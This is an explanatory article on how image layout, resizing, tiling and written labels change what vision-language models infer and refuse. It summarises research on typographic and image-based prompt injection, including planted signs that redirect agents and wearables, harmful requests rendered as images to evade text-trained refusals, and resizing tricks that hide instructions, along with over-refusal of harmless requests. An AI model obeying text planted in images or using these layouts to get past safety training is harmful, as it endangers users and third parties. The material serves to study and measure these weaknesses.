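# How Image Layout Affects What Vision-Language Models Infer and Refuse

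## What these models do with an image, and how layout can be used against them

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, explain charts and describe photographs to blind users, and engineers build them into robots and software agents that act on what a camera shows. Developers train them, like text-only chatbots, to refuse certain requests. The arrangement of words, panels and fragments in an image can change both how the model interprets the image and whether it refuses, so anyone who supplies an image can exploit its layout.

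### From photograph to answer

Suppose a user photographs a restaurant menu and types "Which dishes contain nuts?" The photograph first goes to the vision encoder, a neural network that divides it into small squares and computes a vector for each one. The vector is a list of numbers that describes what the square contains and some of its surroundings. Developers usually train the encoder before they attach it to anything else. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model whose weights anyone can download, began with CLIP-style training, which teaches a network to match pictures with captions.

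A language model works on vectors for pieces of words, so a small connecting network must first convert these image vectors. LLaVA, an early open model, used a single trainable matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents as a deliberately lightweight choice. The newer Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network that also merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The output is a series of visual tokens in the same format as the tokens that represent text.

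The language model then processes the photograph and the question as one sequence, using attention, in which each token gathers information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Many of these models work from left to right, so a token can draw only on what comes before it. The words on the menu reach the model as pixels, like everything else in the photograph, and nothing in the sequence marks who wrote them or whether the model should follow them.

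Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It generates a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the same way it generates any other reply. Companies often put separate filters around the model, but most of the measurements discussed here concern the model without them.

Most models join a ready-made vision encoder to a ready-made language model, as *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes, but the experimental models in that paper have no encoder and pass image patches through one projection layer straight into the language model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a wider move towards using images from early in training. Kimi K3's vision encoder, for example, learned from scratch by predicting the next token, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's encoder and language model were trained together. The difference matters when reading the evidence on safety, because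 much of it comes from the older kind of model, built from ready-made parts.

### Safety training, and why most of it is text

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers train it on sample requests with suitable replies, or have people rate its replies and adjust the model towards the ones people prefer.

The samples are mostly text, partly because the language model usually has its refusals in place before the vision encoder is added. Text samples also take less work to make. A written request is easy to vary a thousand times, but a request that becomes harmful only in combination with a picture needs a suitable picture, and somebody has to check that the pair means what it should. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the company's first broad release of image input, describes one way to reduce this work.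 OpenAI took its existing text examples, replaced some of the words with pictures, and had people remove the poor results. In an internal test after this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

Safety training on text examples does not automatically carry over to pictures. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) attributes this gap to "mismatched generalization", which means that a model's abilities extend further to a new kind of input than its safety training does. The model learned to read words in images by training on enormous numbers of photographs, but its training to refuse used harmful text.

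How much this matters seems to depend on whether the harmful words are in the text or the image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that five of the ten models it tested refused more than 90% of harmful typed requests, whatever image came with them and also without an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested harmful instructions placed in the image, with a written safety reminder alongside. With the reminder, the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT complied with none of the harmful instructions in text form and 51.5% of them in image form. The gaps were smaller for the other two models in that test, at 13.9 percentage points for R1-OneVision and 19.0 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. All three are fairly small open models, and the test used only 100 samples.

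### What counts as layout

Layout is the position, size, order and grouping of the elements in an image or a set of images. On a menu, for example, layout shows which price belongs to which dish. In 2023, outside testers of GPT-4V found that layout affected its output. When two pieces of text were close together in a scientific figure, the model sometimes combined them into a term that does not exist. When they showed it several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

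Those were accidents, but people can also use images deliberately to get a particular result. They can write false words on an object (a misleading label), submit a request as a picture of text (a rendered request), cut a picture into fragments and shuffle them, spread the content over the panels of a comic, or attach a blank picture. Some rearrangements change the meaning, so a model should respond differently. For example, moving a price on a menu can change what a dish costs. The problem is rearrangements that change the response without changing the meaning.

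All of these changes are visible. A separate line of research studies pixel-level perturbations, where an attacker uses an optimisation procedure to compute faint noise that shifts the model's output while the picture looks the same to a person. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "structure-based" injections, such as a sign with words on it, from this invisible noise. Layout changes belong with the visible kind. They require no access to the model's internals, and an ordinary user can make them by accident.

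### Four things that can go wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong answer about the picture, which normally harms the user who supplied it in good faith. Be My Eyes, a service for blind and low-vision people, tried GPT-4V with its users in 2023, and one tester complained that the model had "very confidently" reported an item that was not on the menu. The service warned users not to rely on the tool to check allergens, read prescriptions or cross the street. An outsider can deliberately cause the same kind of error by putting a misleading label on an object.

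A model may also follow text that an outsider has planted in a scene. The user still gives the instruction, but the outsider controls part of what the camera sees, and the harm falls on the user or people nearby. Chang and colleagues point out that a model cannot simply ignore such text, because a sign reading "TURN RIGHT" may direct a car around a roadblock, belong to an unrelated car park, or send the car over a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as planners for agents that edit images or handle household objects. Visible signs often had little influence on the plans, but the models with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the same risk in wearable devices and finds planted text especially effective when the wearer needs a judgement or directions, such as about stairs or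 the way to an exit.

When a model answers a harmful request, the user controls both the picture and the words and is the one trying to get past the safeguard. The victims are usually third parties, although a request about self-harm endangers the user.

The remaining failure is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Typically, an ordinary user attaches an ordinary picture and doesn't get the help they wanted. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call this an availability failure and mention a malicious version in which an adversary attaches an image to somebody else's request. The categories can overlap in this way, as in the wearables tests, where one aim was to make the device refuse its own wearer.

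### Counting answers and refusals

Studies of harmful requests usually report an attack success rate, the share of those requests that the model answers. With thousands of replies to check, researchers use a judge model to label which ones count as answers, often a second language model with a written rubric.

The resulting number is easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two equally unsafe systems, each of which gives unsafe replies half the time. The judge labels 80% of the replies correctly for both, but it more often mistakes unsafe replies for safe ones with the first system and safe replies for unsafe ones with the second. As a result, the first scores 0.46 on average and the second 0.60. The score also depends on the number of attempts. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding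 at least once in 392 tries. One published method drew 392 replies for each request and was then compared with a rival that got only one.

Refusal seems easier to judge automatically than harmfulness. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 2,869 replies. The judges were reasonably reliable on clearly harmful replies and much weaker on harmless replies about sensitive topics. Their majority vote had a false-positive rate of 0.234 (harmless replies judged harmful) and a false-negative rate of 0.422 (harmful replies missed). In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal for 95.3% of 85,927 replies, though agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

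To learn what an image contributes, a study also needs a text-only control with the same content. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate of four open models was 31.61 percentage points lower when unsafe requests came as image plus text than when they came as text alone. This comparison works only if both versions contain the same request. Otherwise, the model may have answered because the image made the request less clear. *MMAligner* checked this with two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which rated the intent as matching in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs, respectively.

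Even a careful attack success rate covers only harmful requests, which leaves a basic ambiguity that Zhang and colleagues explain. Two hypothetical models might behave identically on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain text before an image is added.

| Invented example | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, text only | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
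| Model A, with image | 40 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Model B, with image | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The attack success rate doubles from 20% to 40% in both models. Model A now refuses fewer harmful and harmless requests, and its total refusals fall from 100 to 68 out of 200. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in its refusal threshold. Model B's threshold has not moved, and it still refuses 100 requests, but more of them are harmless because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Making Model A stricter would restore its old behaviour, while making Model B stricter would block more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones.

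Models can compare very differently once their refusals of harmless requests are counted. Tan and colleagues gave 20 models harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics. In plain text, the attack success rate was 4.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 23.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which makes the Qwen model look about five times as safe. But it also refused 34% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% for the Llama model.

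Large developers now publish some information about both how their models handle harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has separate entries for text-to-text and image-to-text safety and comments on unjustified refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports over-refusal alongside the safe handling of harmful requests. However, its dedicated image test consists of disallowed requests that combine text and images, and such a test would give Model A and Model B the same score. Telling them apart requires harmless requests in the same visual form, which *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes. Its typed prompt is always a request to describe the image, and the writing in the image is a dangerous request in some cases and a harmless one, such as a request for a cake recipe, in others.

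## How an image becomes tokens, and what remains of its layout

Rearranging an image can change a model's answer only if the rearrangement survives the conversion into visual tokens. Shrinking the image can make small words unreadable, and cutting it into pieces can split a word. The layout that survives may be encoded in the tokens themselves or only in their order. Researchers have tried to determine which by shuffling the tokens and by editing the position encodings.

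### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, starts by fitting every image into a square of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies as a version of CLIP, divides the square into patches 14 pixels wide. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, give the number of patches as

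N = HW / P²

LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch becomes one visual token, so a photograph of an empty beach and a scan of a densely printed contract both get 576 tokens.

Qwen3-VL, a newer design, keeps an image close to its own size and shape. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, and it merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so a token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 1024 by 768 pixels gives 64 by 48 patches, or 3,072, which merge into 32 by 24 tokens, or 768. Two marker tokens, one before the image and one after it, bring the total to 770. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, merges patches the same way, but its patches are 14 pixels wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). It needs about 1,000 tokens for the same image.

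The encoder next converts each patch into a vector. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 588 numbers, pᵢ. The encoder multiplies this list by a learned matrix E, the same one for every patch. CLIP then adds a vector eᵢ that it has learned for position i in the grid:

xᵢ = E pᵢ + eᵢ

The added vector encodes the patch's absolute position. Without it, identical patches of blue sky in the top left and bottom right corners would produce the same vector, and later layers could not distinguish them.

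Qwen2.5-VL instead uses a rotary position code, as *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) explains in comparing the two models. The encoder rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with the patch's row and column, and adds nothing to the patch vector. Suppose each column adds 10 degrees. The rotation is 50 degrees for a patch in column 5 and 80 degrees for one in column 8, and the comparison between them depends on the difference of 30 degrees. That difference is the same for any two patches three columns apart, wherever they are in the image.

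With a rotary code, position enters the patch vectors gradually. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the inner vectors of Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model that uses such a code, to tell which of three positions a square occupied. At the start of the encoder, the classifiers were at chance (29% correct). Position became readable over the first five layers, and accuracy levelled off by the tenth.

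### Which pieces can exchange information

In attention, each token i has a query vector qᵢ and each token j a key vector kⱼ, both lists of d numbers. How well they match sets a score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and token i receives information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights.

Any two tokens could exchange information in this way, but designers can restrict which pairs do, and this affects how early the encoder can combine two parts of an image. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on. Qwen2.5-VL saves computation by limiting exchanges in most layers to patches within the same window of 112 by 112 pixels, or 8 by 8 patches. Only the eighth, sixteenth, twenty-fourth and last of its encoder's 32 layers connect the whole image, as Cui, Yang and colleagues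 (2026) describe in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* If a word straddles a window border, its two parts therefore can't exchange information until the eighth layer.

After the last encoder layer, the Qwen models place the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and pass them through the connecting network, which consists of two learned matrices, W₁ and W₂, with a simple non-linear function g between them:

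v = W₂ g(W₁ [f₁; f₂; f₃; f₄])

The result v is one visual token. LLaVA-1.5 uses a similar network but applies it to each patch separately. Qwen3-VL also sends features from several encoder layers directly into the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack, so some information bypasses the encoder's final layers.

The language model receives the visual tokens row by row and attaches its own position codes. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, another open model, number the tokens consecutively, like words in a sentence. The Qwen models give each token separate numbers for time, row and column. All these language models process each token using only earlier tokens as context, so every visual token can affect how they process a question typed after the image, but not the reverse.

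InternVL3 cuts a large image into tiles and encodes each tile separately, along with a small overview of the whole image. The table gives the earliest stage at which two parts of the input can affect each other in these designs.

| Two pieces of the input | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 with tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring patches in the same window or tile | First encoder layer | First encoder layer | First encoder layer |
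| Distant parts of one image | First encoder layer | Eighth encoder layer | Language model, or the encoder for whatever is legible in the overview |
| Two separate images | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| An image and the question after it | Language model | Language model | Language model |

The vision encoder thus processes two halves of a sentence together when they are in one small image, but halves in separate image files are first processed together in the language model. The visual tokens soon stop changing much inside the language model. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced the visual tokens at a late layer of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with the same tokens from an earlier layer. The captions kept almost the same meaning, whereas the same swap with text tokens damaged them. Deleting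 the visual tokens partway through the language model hurt captions more than one-token answers. The model probably combines fragments from separate images largely in the text tokens, which continue to take in information from the image through the later layers.

### What resizing blurs

Commercial services also limit image size, and users rarely learn how a service has changed their picture. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the rules for seven models and checked them against the token counts that the services reported. They also tested the models on random five-character codes in black print on a grey background, and recorded the capital-letter height at which each model read half the codes. The last column below shows the height they predict for a very large photograph.

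| Service and models | Default rule | What a 4000 × 3000 photo becomes | Letter height needed in a 7680 × 4320 photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | At most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 pixels | 11 to 13 pixels |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | At most 1,120 tokens | 1,064 tokens | 13 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Full size, but no image above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 pixels | The service rejects the photo |
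| Qwen3.8-27B | At most 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 pixels | About 10 pixels |

On a background 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller. On one 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12.0 pixels tall instead of 4.2. Claude's older, stricter size limit offered a way to check whether shrinking the image was the cause. On the largest background, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking was the cause, letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On a background half as wide, the ratios were about 1.55 and matched the prediction less closely.

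The models rarely claimed to read codes that had become too small, but Gemini often gave confident wrong answers about small details in photographs. Vohra and Xu asked the models 601 multiple-choice questions about such details and examined the cases where a model answered wrongly from the whole photo but correctly when also given sections cropped from the original. Claude and Gemini each said they could not tell in about half of their cases. Gemini was confident in all the rest, so it gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of its cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A list of plausible options encourages guessing more than a random code does.

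Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, put the loss into a formula that a user can apply before sending an image. If an object is m pixels wide, the system shrinks the image by a factor s, and a token covers t pixels, then the object spans

S = ms / t

tokens. One of their architectural drawings measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels and contains symbols 74 pixels wide. To fit a limit of 2,500 tokens of 32 pixels each, the drawing must shrink to about 17% of its width. The symbols end up about 13 pixels wide, or 0.40 of a token.

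The required S varies between models and is falling. The S at which models found half the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 receive the same number of tokens per image, but Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to find objects with 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. A figure for the smallest legible detail therefore goes out of date quickly, even when the resizing rule stays the same.

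### Images whose content changes when they shrink

Shrinking an image can erase some patterns and leave others unchanged. If a system halves an image's width by averaging each pair of side-by-side pixels, a pair with brightness 100 and 100 becomes one pixel of 100, and so does a pair with 60 and 140. A person looking at the original would see an even surface in the first case and a stripe in the second, but the model receives the same number for both.

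In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this effect to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. In one pair, a person counts three marks in one image and two in the other. They built 45 pairs for the open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. Every pair matched exactly, while none of 147 controls did. Further reasoning cannot help a model distinguish the images in such a pair, because resizing removes the difference before the model receives them.

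These pairs are hard to obtain in practice. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing configurations and found that the construction was possible in the 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number ratio, but impossible in the three with other ratios. They also resized 200 benchmark images to suit the method. Of these, 48 yielded a pair, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Ordinary photographs are seldom a suitable size, though an adversary can choose the size.

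Older work, which Cakiroglu and colleagues trace to 2019, produces the opposite effect, in which shrinking an image reveals content that a person cannot make out in the original. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that instructions hidden this way could redirect Gemini 2.5 Flash. Existing defences are designed to stop chosen content from appearing in the smaller image, so they do nothing against marks that disappear. In both cases, a reviewer or filter that inspects the full-size image does not see the picture the model receives. Sending images to the model at their original resolution avoids the problem but requires processing more tokens.

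### Tiles and their borders

Tiling lets an encoder built for small squares handle a large image. By default, InternVL3 cuts an image into up to 12 tiles, each 448 pixels square and encoded as 256 tokens. It adds an overview of the whole image at the same size, which brings the maximum to 3,328 tokens. If a tile border runs through a word, the encoder processes the two halves separately. The overview contains the whole word, but it may be too small to read.

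Borders cut through small objects fairly often. In the images Shi and colleagues used, a plain 2 by 2 division cut through 9% to 19% of the objects the model had to find. They divided the images before sending them, but the geometry is the same when a model divides them internally. *MRD* (2025) found that crop size mattered on V* Bench, a test about small objects in large photos. Crops of 112 pixels worked best overall, but in several cases they did worse than other sizes because they broke objects into fragments.

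Tiling seems to impair the reading of words more than the recognition of other content. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 2 by 2 division raised accuracy on illustrated science questions from 71.34% to 73.53%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, every tiled version did worse than the untiled baseline. A 3 by 3 division without an overview also did poorly. Large images can instead be passed whole to the encoder at their own resolution, which *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) found to be as accurate as tiling or better on several benchmarks.

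Overlapping views avoid most of the damage. Shi and colleagues recommend that neighbouring views overlap by the width of one object and that no view show the object smaller than the whole image did. They prove that such a division cannot lower the expected share of objects found, assuming that more tokens per object and less content per view do not hurt. Divisions that broke the size rule lowered this share in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data. When Vohra and Xu sent an overview together with up to nine overlapping tiles, accuracy on small details rose by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Undoing the service's shrinking explains only part of the gain, because tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on photos that Claude had already received at full size. They suspect that tiles also help because a small object fills more of each image.

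*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that as an image gets larger, its token count rises by whole tiles in InternVL and in much smaller steps, set by the patch grid, in Qwen models from Qwen2-VL on. In both, one extra row of pixels can push an image over a threshold and rearrange the image tokens the language model receives.

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, measured what such a switch does. They compared pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width, some on either side of a threshold and others nearby on the same side. Across seven open models and four benchmarks, answers changed between right and wrong an average of 5.59 percentage points more often when the pair crossed a threshold. The average difference was largest for questions about scanned documents, at 7.32 points. In one example, MiniCPM-V-4.5 went from four tiles to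 two, and its answer to a question about a player's number changed from "24" to "1". To separate the effect of the tiling from that of the pixels, Lin and colleagues also kept the image fixed and changed only the tiling or token grid. In four models, this changed more answers than altering the pixels did.

When a switch in tiling caused an error, the model could often still read the text, so a word cut in half doesn't explain many of these errors. Lin and colleagues collected 300 of them, and in 59.3% the model could transcribe the right answer from the same visual tokens once it was told what to read. In LLaVA-NeXT, they also blocked attention to the region that held the answer. Under the tiling that led to a correct answer, this changed 82.1% of answers, after subtracting the effect of blocking other regions. Under the tiling that led to an error, it changed only 38.5%, so the model was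 relying less on information that was still in the tokens.

### Shuffling the visual tokens

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how much token order matters to LLaVA-1.5. They shuffled the 576 visual tokens from the image encoder before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.1% on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there, and from 56.59% to 56.26% on CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about position. It fell by 0.85 points on VQAv2 and 2.74 points on GQA, both general question sets. They then retrained the model with fewer tokens by averaging neighbouring ones, down to a single token for the whole image. The largest loss on three benchmarks was 8.5%.

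They concluded that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", and they proposed a cause. As the tokens enter the language model, the vectors for text have lengths (norms) of about 0.3 to 1, and those for images have lengths of about 10 to 1,000. The attention score from earlier can be written as

sᵢⱼ = ‖qᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖ cos φ / √d

where ‖qᵢ‖ and ‖kⱼ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and φ is the angle between them, which the rotary position code changes. Very long image vectors would produce very large scores. Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns in training to scale these scores down, and that the small turns of the position code then have little effect on the outcome.

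To test this, they retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors of about the same length as text vectors. Accuracy on a synthetic set of questions about coloured shapes rose from 56.63% to 59.30%. When they also supplied features from earlier encoder layers, which retain more local detail, it reached 64.80%. Changing the lengths alone slightly lowered accuracy on the relative position of shapes. The lengths may therefore contribute to the problem, but they do not account for most of it. These measurements cover only LLaVA-1.5.

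Qi and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the small losses, which is that the benchmarks may require little information about layout. A model can say that an image contains a dog without knowing where the dog is. Cui and colleagues note that the same shuffle sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues had run the shuffle a year earlier on ten benchmarks, with LLaVA-1.5 and two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. One benchmark, MME, has scores in the thousands and distorts their averages. On the other nine, the average loss works out at 1.0 point for LLaVA-1.5, 4.8 for LLaVA-NeXT and 8.4 for LLaVA-OneVision. Questions about charts account for much of the difference:

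| ChartQA accuracy | Original order | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.92% | 14.08% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.06% | 34.55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 93.52% | 58.26% |

LLaVA-1.5 could hardly read charts, so its score had little room to fall. The two models that could read them lost more than 30 points. The finding that token order matters little therefore applies to an old model and easy questions, and it does not extend to tasks in which a number has meaning only alongside its label.

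Lee and colleagues also shuffled the image itself before encoding. They cut pictures into grids of 2, 4, 8 or 14 pieces per side and rearranged the pieces, so the encoder combined each piece with the wrong neighbours. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to this on mathematical figures and scientific diagrams. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT lost little on the mathematical figures, where their scores were already low. Experiments on whether models refuse shuffled harmful images also rearrange the image rather than the finished tokens.

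### Editing the position code

Shuffling finished tokens has another weakness as a test of layout. The encoder has already attached a position code to each patch and mixed it into the vectors, so a token from the top left corner may still carry information about its original position after the shuffle.

*Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) zeroed or scrambled the position codes in both the encoder and the language model. It tested Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Mono-InternVL. Cui and colleagues report that spatial understanding depended more on the encoder's position codes than on the language model's.

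Cui and colleagues then tested whether the encoder's code is enough to determine an answer. They left every pixel in place but gave each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, the cup's patches now carry column numbers to the right of the plate's. On 383 left–right questions from CV-Bench, they compared the model's answers with those it gave when they actually flipped the image.

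| Share of answers that match those for the flipped image | Original image | Original pixels, mirrored column code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

These figures overstate how cleanly the code controls direction. With two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer counts as a match, and shifting the column code by half the image's width also reversed most answers. What'sUp, a set of photographs with four possible answers, is a stricter test. Among questions the models had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, the mirrored code moved 72.1% to 94.9% of answers to the opposite side, depending on the model. Most of the rest changed to "on" or "under", or stayed the same.

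The edit also affects written words. When Qwen2.5-VL had to read a single printed word with the column code mirrored, it never got the word right. About a third of its readings began with the letters of the word spelled backwards, compared with 3% to 4% for a control word. The letter shapes had not moved, so the model must have taken their order at least partly from the code.

The position code affects left–right answers mainly in the layers where the encoder connects distant parts of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the code in the four layers that span the whole image reversed 95.4% of the left–right answers that the model had got right for both versions, as many as mirroring it in all 32 layers. Mirroring it in the 28 windowed layers reversed only 6.7%. Surprisingly, given the encoder's design, mirroring it in the last layer alone reversed 72.5%.

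Cui and colleagues found almost no evidence that the language model uses the position numbers or order of visual tokens to tell left from right within a single image. Mirroring the position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers in this group, and reversing the order of the tokens within each row changed about as few. The position-number test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its column numbers rotate the vectors by only tiny angles. The same edit changes the angles far more in InternVL3-2B, but it still had little effect. The results for up and down are less clear. Reversing the order of the rows changed 16.9% to 18.7% of answers in two Qwen2.5-VL models, but other changes to the order also altered many answers.

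The language model's codes still have some effect. After Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, accuracy on left and right fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%, no better than chance. The models still answered a few questions consistently, and mirroring both the order and the numbers in the language model reversed close to 30% of those answers. Cui and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters, and they did not test charts, where Lee and colleagues had seen the largest losses from shuffling.

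These results help explain the LLaVA-1.5 shuffle. If that model's encoder also includes position information in its tokens, shuffling them does not erase the layout. However, Cui and colleagues did not run their test on LLaVA-1.5.

The order of the pieces matters more when the encoder processes them separately. Cui and colleagues split images into a left and a right tile for InternVL3-2B and left out the overview. Accuracy on left–right questions fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the two tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%. Each tile's position codes describe places only within that tile, so only the order of the tiles indicated which was on the left. With the model's usual tiles and overview, reversing the token order across the image changed only 2.8% of the left–right answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image.

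## When written words override what the picture shows

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label could change how CLIP, the network behind LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, classified an object. In its summary of that work, *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) says that CLIP classified labelled objects according to the label's text, regardless of how they looked.

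Early vision-language models shared much of this weakness. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes when the wrong word is chosen at random, but they still make many when it fits the picture and the question.

### How a label reaches CLIP's summary of an image

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of entries. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web made the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of other pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its image vector v with the text vector t for each candidate description, such as "a photo of a clock" or "a photo of a taxi", and picks the description with the highest value of

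similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The network places a photograph of a taxi close to the phrase "a photo of a taxi", and it can do the same with a photograph of the written word "taxi". Many training images contain writing, including about half of those in LAION-2B, a widely used collection, according to a count cited by Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. If captions repeat that writing, as they probably do for book covers and shop signs, the network can easily find the right caption by reading it. When a clock stands next to a note that reads "taxi", a single image vector has to represent both, and the word can influence it more than the clock does.

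CLIP forms this vector in an extra token, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch. In each layer, the class token collects information from the patches through attention. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so some heads can specialise.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, located the attention heads that carry information about written words. They placed a wrong class name at a random spot in each image of a 100-class set. After every layer, they trained one simple classifier on the class token to name the object and another to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model.

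They then scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to patches went to patches with writing:

T = Σ (attention to patches with writing / attention to all patches)

The sum runs over the test images. Most heads showed no preference for writing. In the smallest model, the few heads with unusually high scores were all in the second half of the layers, and the classifier could identify the word reliably only after those layers. To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed where the heads attended. The class token directs part of its attention to itself. Increasing that share, which leaves less for the patches, made the misleading word less likely to determine the prediction. Decreasing it had the opposite effect.

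Attention shows which patches a head draws on, but not what it passes on from them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore use a formula that combines attention with content:

∂Fᵢ(u) / ∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (Vⱼ(u) − Fᵢ(u))

Here i is the token that receives information, such as the class token, and j is a patch. The softmax function turns the attention score sᵢⱼ, defined earlier, into the weight Aᵢⱼ. The vector u is a direction that may represent a concept, such as the presence of lettering. Vⱼ(u) measures how far the information from patch j points in that direction. Fᵢ(u) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vⱼ(u) is the weighted sum of these values over all patches, or the amount of the concept that reaches token i. The left side is the rate at which this amount changes as token i attends slightly more to patch j.

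Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.2 to a patch with lettering, 0.5 to a cat's face and 0.3 to the background, and the lettering concept has a strength of 5 in the first patch and 0 in the other two. The class token then receives 0.2 × 5 = 1. Each patch's attribution is its weight times the difference between its strength and that amount, which gives 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 for the lettering, −0.5 for the face and −0.3 for the background. The lettering ranks first, whereas ranking by attention weight alone would put the face first.

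Nobody knows in advance which direction stands for lettering, so Liu and colleagues tried random ones, 16 for every dimension of the vectors. They used images with writing at known places and averaged the positive attributions over the patches with writing (m⁺) and over the remaining patches (m⁻). Each head's score is the average, over directions and images, of

m⁺ / (m⁺ + m⁻)

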